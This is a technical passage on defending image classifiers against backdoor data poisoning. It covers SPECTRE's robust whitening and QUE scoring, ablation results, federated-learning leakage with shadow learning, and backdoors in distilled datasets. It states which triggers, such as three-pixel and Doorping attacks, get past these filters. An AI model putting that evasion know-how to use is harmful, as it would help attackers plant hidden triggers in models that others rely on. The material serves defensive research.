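Without whitening, the poison raises the variance on the quiet axis from 1 to 4.04, which is still the smallest of any axis. QUE therefore gives the least weight to the one direction that reveals the poison, and does worse than the squared norm. No value of α fixes this, since every α above zero favours the directions with more variance.

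Whitening with the covariance of all the points hides the poison and reduces QUE to the squared norm. Moving the poisoned images further away barely makes them easier to detect, because it also inflates the covariance used for whitening. After whitening, the squared projection of their centre on the quiet axis always stays below (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, while the other 99 axes add noise with a standard deviation of 14 to the squared norm.

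With the clean covariance, the low-variance axis stands out and all three scores improve. Scoring by the top eigenvector works best, as expected when there is a single outlier direction.

Wang and colleagues' theorem for α = ∞ covers this last case. If the whitened distance between the centres is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ bounds the poison's whitened variance, the filter cuts the poisoned fraction from ε to the order of ε³, or any other fixed power. At ε = 0.01, √(log(1/ε)) is about 2.1, while the factor √(6/ε) in the earlier lemma is about 24. The constants differ, and Wang and colleagues do not specify theirs, so these numbers illustrate only how the requirements grow as poison gets rarer.

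The theorem requires on the order of d²/ε³ data points. For 32 dimensions and ε = 0.15, that is about 300,000 if the hidden constants are one.

### The steps of SPECTRE

The 2019 experiments whitened the data using a separate clean sample. Hayase and colleagues assume that the defender has no such sample, so they estimate the clean covariance from the poisoned data. For the class under suspicion, their defence works as follows.

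1. Centre the representations and project them on the k directions of largest variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a method that resists outliers.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Compute QUE scores with α = 4.
5. Remove the 1.5εn highest-scoring images, where εn is the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The first step is necessary because a class has too few images for 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee for the robust estimate requires on the order of k²/ε² points, which would be 250,000 even with k = 50 and ε = 0.1. The theory therefore does not cover the experiments, and the evidence for the estimate is how well it worked in them.

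The robust estimate comes from a 2017 method by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which is also a filter. It first pairs up the points and replaces each pair with its difference divided by √2, which halves the number of points. This cancels the unknown mean and keeps the covariance, but it nearly doubles the corrupted fraction, since one poisoned image spoils a pair. The method then relies on the data being Gaussian, in which case the covariance determines the variance of every quadratic function of the coordinates. If some quadratic function varies more than the current covariance allows, outliers must be responsible, and the filter removes the points where that function is most extreme. It repeats this until no such function remains.

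For the fourth step, Wang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote SPECTRE, use their version of the exponent, which divides by ‖Σ‖ − 1. Hayase and colleagues say the results are not sensitive to α.

The fifth step always removes some clean images. With 500 poisoned images the defence removes 750, so at least 250 of them are clean, or 5% of the class. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% in the pixel attacks. The number removed also matters little, because most of the poisoned images rank among the first εn.

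### Separating the score from the whitening

Hayase and colleagues tested their full defence and versions with parts removed on 18 attacks. These included pixel triggers, periodic triggers (which add a regular wave pattern to the image) and label-consistent attacks. In a label-consistent attack, the attacker leaves the label correct but distorts the image to make it hard to classify and adds a small patch in the corners, so the network learns to rely on the patch. One variant makes the distorted images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator.

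The next table combines those results with those for Tran and colleagues' defence against the same attacks. Each entry is the number of poisoned images removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Top eigenvector, no whitening | QUE, no whitening | QUE, covariance of all points | QUE, robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
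| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| GAN, correct labels | 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| All 18 attacks | 5,250 | 2,254 | 2,819 | 4,070 | 5,211 |

Replacing the top eigenvector with QUE and changing nothing else raises the share of poison removed from 43% to 54%. Most of that gain comes from the GAN attack with 250 images and the attack with two periodic patterns and 500 images. Whitening raises the share to 78%, and the robust estimate raises it to 99%. Without whitening, QUE finds none of the poison in the attacks with 125 images and a pixel or periodic trigger.

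The column for the covariance of all points probably gives little information about QUE in particular, because the score should behave roughly like the squared norm when it uses that covariance. On label-consistent attacks, this version removed 1,738 of 1,750 poisoned images, so the robust estimate could remove at most 12 more.

The table leaves out the top-eigenvector score after robust whitening, so it can't be used to isolate what QUE adds to the full defence. The best evidence for that is the earlier comparison on the one-pixel attack with 500 images. On the whitened data, QUE left no poisoned images, while the top-eigenvector score left 118. Whitening made the top-eigenvector score worse on this attack, since it left only 29 without whitening.

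The cause is the large effective dimension of a strong attack, whose signal is spread over many directions. The top eigenvector therefore points 35.7 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned centres. A poisoned image near the middle along that eigenvector gets a low score, even if it is far out along several others. The squared norm does well here because it sums over all directions.

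The squared norm fails on a different attack, which uses three pixels and only 62 poisoned images. The poisoned images vary strongly along one direction and very little along the rest. Even after whitening, the clean images have some large variances of their own, which hide the poison when the score sums over all directions. But the top eigenvector lines up well with the poison. The full defence with QUE scoring removed 57 of the 62 poisoned images.

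Hayase and colleagues conclude that the better simple score depends on the strength of the signal. The signal is stronger when there are more poisoned images and weaker when the attacker divides them among more triggers. The practical argument for QUE is that a defender cannot know the strength in advance, and one setting of α handled both strong and weak signals.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that the poisoned group varies less than the clean one in every whitened direction. The strong one-pixel attack doesn't satisfy this assumption, so the theorem can't explain why a finite α was useful there when the top eigenvector failed.

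### Attacks with several triggers

In attacks that labelled trucks as deer, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poisoned images whenever there were 125 or more, whether the attacker used one, two or three pixels. When it missed nearly all of them, as with 31 images split among three pixels, the backdoor did not work even without SPECTRE.

Results vary more on other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks on nine of these pairs, and the next table totals the counts for each kind of attack.

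| Attack | Poisoned images per pair | Removed by top eigenvector, no whitening | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 76% | 99.6% |
| One pixel | 125 | 11% | 98% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 7% | 85% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0.6% | 48% |

SPECTRE beats the older defence by a wide margin in every row, but it is clearly weaker against three triggers. The 48% is an average over nine pairs. SPECTRE removed at least 86% of the poisoned images on four of them and 38% or fewer on the other five.

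On three of those five it removed at most one image out of 125. After retraining, test images with all three pixels altered fooled the network 35%, 67% and 21% of the time, compared with 54%, 53% and 21% with no defence. With 500 images, the worst case was planes labelled as trucks, where SPECTRE missed 126 of the poisoned images and the backdoor still worked 58% of the time.

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the hard cases the network merges the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined. If so, no score computed at the examined layer could separate the two groups. Scoring several layers would test this. Another possible explanation is that splitting 125 images three ways leaves about 42 per trigger, which may be too few to stand out from sampling noise. The nine-pair experiment does not compare QUE with the two simpler scores, so we cannot tell from it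 whether a different α would have recovered some of the missed images.

### Using the average score to choose the dimension and the class

The defender still has to choose k, the number of directions to keep, and no single value works for every attack. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that contains the poison, which tends to happen with weak attacks. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where clean images have heavy tails, which makes the robust covariance estimate inaccurate. k had to be at most 55 for a GAN attack with 500 images, but at least 85 for a two-pixel attack with 31 images.

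Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average QUE score. For each candidate k, they run the whole filter, compute the covariance of the remaining images, use it to whiten all the images, including the removed ones, and average their QUE scores. If the filter removed the poisoned images, the covariance comes from clean images, so the poisoned images lie far from the rest after whitening and raise the average.

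| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The earlier objection to choosing α by the average score does not apply here, because α stays at 4. But a similar bias is possible, because with a larger k there are more directions in which the variance can be high by chance. The results suggest that this bias was small compared with the effect of the poison.

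The defender can use the same quantity to identify the target class, by repeating the search over k for every class and picking the class with the highest average score. This rule picked the right class in every attack whose trigger worked more than a third of the time. But because it always picks exactly one class, the defender would remove some images even from a data set with no poison, and would miss one class if an attacker targeted two. A threshold on the average score, set from classes known to be clean, would be a natural addition.

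The defence also needs a lot of computation, because the search runs the robust estimate once for each class and each k. Hayase and colleagues used about 200 CPU-core hours for all the defences in their experiments and about 100 GPU hours to train the networks.

### When poisoned data keep arriving

In all these tests the defender filters the data once and retrains. In the federated learning that Wang and colleagues studied, a few malicious clients keep sending poison over a long period. Any filter lets a little of it through in each round, and the missed poison accumulates until the model has learned the trigger. They call this backdoor leakage.

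SPECTRE slowed the attack more than the other defences tested but did not prevent it. With 15% of clients malicious and 1,200 rounds of training on EMNIST, a handwritten-character dataset, the trigger still worked 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it worked 76% of the time, the lowest figure among the nine existing defences in that comparison.

The paper's own remedy, shadow learning, trains two models and uses the filter for only one of them. The first model trains on all the updates without any defence, and the second trains only on the updates that pass the filter. The second model stops training early, before the remaining poison can take effect, and makes the final decision whenever the first model predicts the target class. With SPECTRE as the filter, the trigger's success rate fell to 0.7% on EMNIST and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. With 45% of clients malicious, the rates were 5% and 19%.

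QUE scores also helped to find the target class here. In 20 runs on EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, the method always kept the true target among its suspected classes, as long as the defender could rule out at least one of the ten classes beforehand.

The results depend heavily on what the server scores. In most of these experiments, each client sends the average representation of its images with the target label. Wang and colleagues also tried a more private version that averages over all of a client's images. This worked nearly as well when the clients had similar data, but when each client had its own mix of characters, the trigger succeeded between 57% and 74% of the time, because ordinary differences between clients hid the malicious clients.

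### Poison inside a distilled data set

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images that train a network almost as well, for example 100 images in place of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, consider an attacker who runs the distillation as a service. Poisoning 1% of the finished set in the usual way alters only one of the 100 images, and the trigger then succeeded only 15% of the time. Their stronger attack, Doorping, keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation and succeeded close to 100% of the time in all their settings.

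They tried nine defences, including SPECTRE, against their attacks and concluded that none protects effectively. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10.

Dataset distillation breaks two of the method's conditions. A distilled CIFAR-10 has ten images per class, too few to estimate a covariance in even ten dimensions. The filter also looks for a minority that differs from a clean majority, but distillation optimises every synthetic image, so the trigger may influence more than a few of them. A defender who can obtain the original images would do better to score those. This helps against the simpler of the two attacks by Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker stamps a fixed trigger on the original images before distilling them. The other attack, Doorping, adds its trigger during distillation, so the original images contain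 no trace of it.
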